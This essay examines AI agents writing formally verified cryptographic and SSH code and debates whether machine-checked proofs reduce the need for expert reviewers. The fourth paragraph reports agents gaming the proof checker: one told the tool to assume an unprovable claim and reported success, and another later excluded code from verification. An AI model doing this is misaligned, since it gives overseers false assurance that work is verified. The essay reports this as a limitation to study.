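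In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software, including encryption routines and programs for secure connections, and prove claims about it. The proof tool accepted 49,280 claims about nearly 78,000 lines of code, almost all of it AI-written. For one encryption scheme, about six hours of human supervision replaced roughly six weeks of work by a junior developer. That is a 40-fold saving in time, or about 20-fold once Philipp includes review and preparing the agents' instructions. This is only one comparison, but even a much smaller saving would be important.

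Most of the proofs show only that the code won't fail in certain ways while running, for example by reading past the end of a list. Hardly any of the larger programs were proved to do what they are meant to do. In the SSH code, an agent put two ingredients of the secret key in the wrong order. The tool accepted every proof because nobody had specified the order. The mistake was discovered only when the program tried to exchange an encrypted message with OpenSSH, a different implementation.

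In another program, the specification itself was wrong for all but the smallest version of an encryption scheme. Official test results for the larger versions exposed the mistake. Both faults were easy to catch because the software follows a public standard, so independent programs and correct answers already exist. A developer adding a new feature to a kernel often has neither to check against.

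The agents also tried to get around the proof tool. When one couldn't prove a claim, it told the tool to assume the claim was true and reported success. Philipp banned this, and the agent began to exclude parts of the code from the proof instead. He can't ban exclusions too, because some code, such as the networking code, has to be left out. A person still has to check that each exclusion is justified.

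The proofs don't cover several other things. The compiler could introduce a fault. The program takes its random numbers from the operating system, and encryption fails if those are predictable. An attacker might work out a secret key from how long a calculation takes. Philipp tested for such timing leaks but didn't prove there were none.

### Would fewer experts be enough?

Kleppmann argues in *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* that if AI writes both the code and the proof, people can use the code "without having to even look at it". The shortage of people who can write proofs would then stop mattering, and most of those who now review difficult code could do something else. If he is right, a growing share of kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries will come with proofs, and specialists will spend fewer hours on each change.

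Sceptics think people will still have to judge what the software should do and whether the tools can be trusted. Philipp, despite his success with the agents, says the job left for people is to check the specification against the standard. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* adds that verified systems remain mostly isolated, so a proof about one component gives little assurance about a program built from many. Sceptics therefore expect serious faults to keep turning up in verified software, mainly in wrong specifications and in the parts that nobody verified. They expect projects to need about as many people who understand the subject as before, but to have them read specifications rather than code.

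Machine-checked proofs can probably replace much of the expert review of code with a short and stable specification. Once a few cryptographers have agreed on an exact description of a cipher, a machine can check a proof that each implementation matches it. A developer can then rewrite the code a hundred times to make it faster without the cryptographers reading any of the new versions. Experts would still have to deal with timing leaks, but a handful of them could cover far more code than they do now.

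The sceptics' case is stronger for software like the Linux kernel's memory management. Many patches there change what the code is supposed to do, so someone would also have to revise and recheck the specification. Much of the intended behaviour isn't written down in one place, and the people best able to write it down are the same overworked maintainers. Telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs in curl likewise depends on what the project promises its users. Writing those promises out precisely enough for a proof checker could save a lot of reviewing later, but it would first take more of the experts' time.
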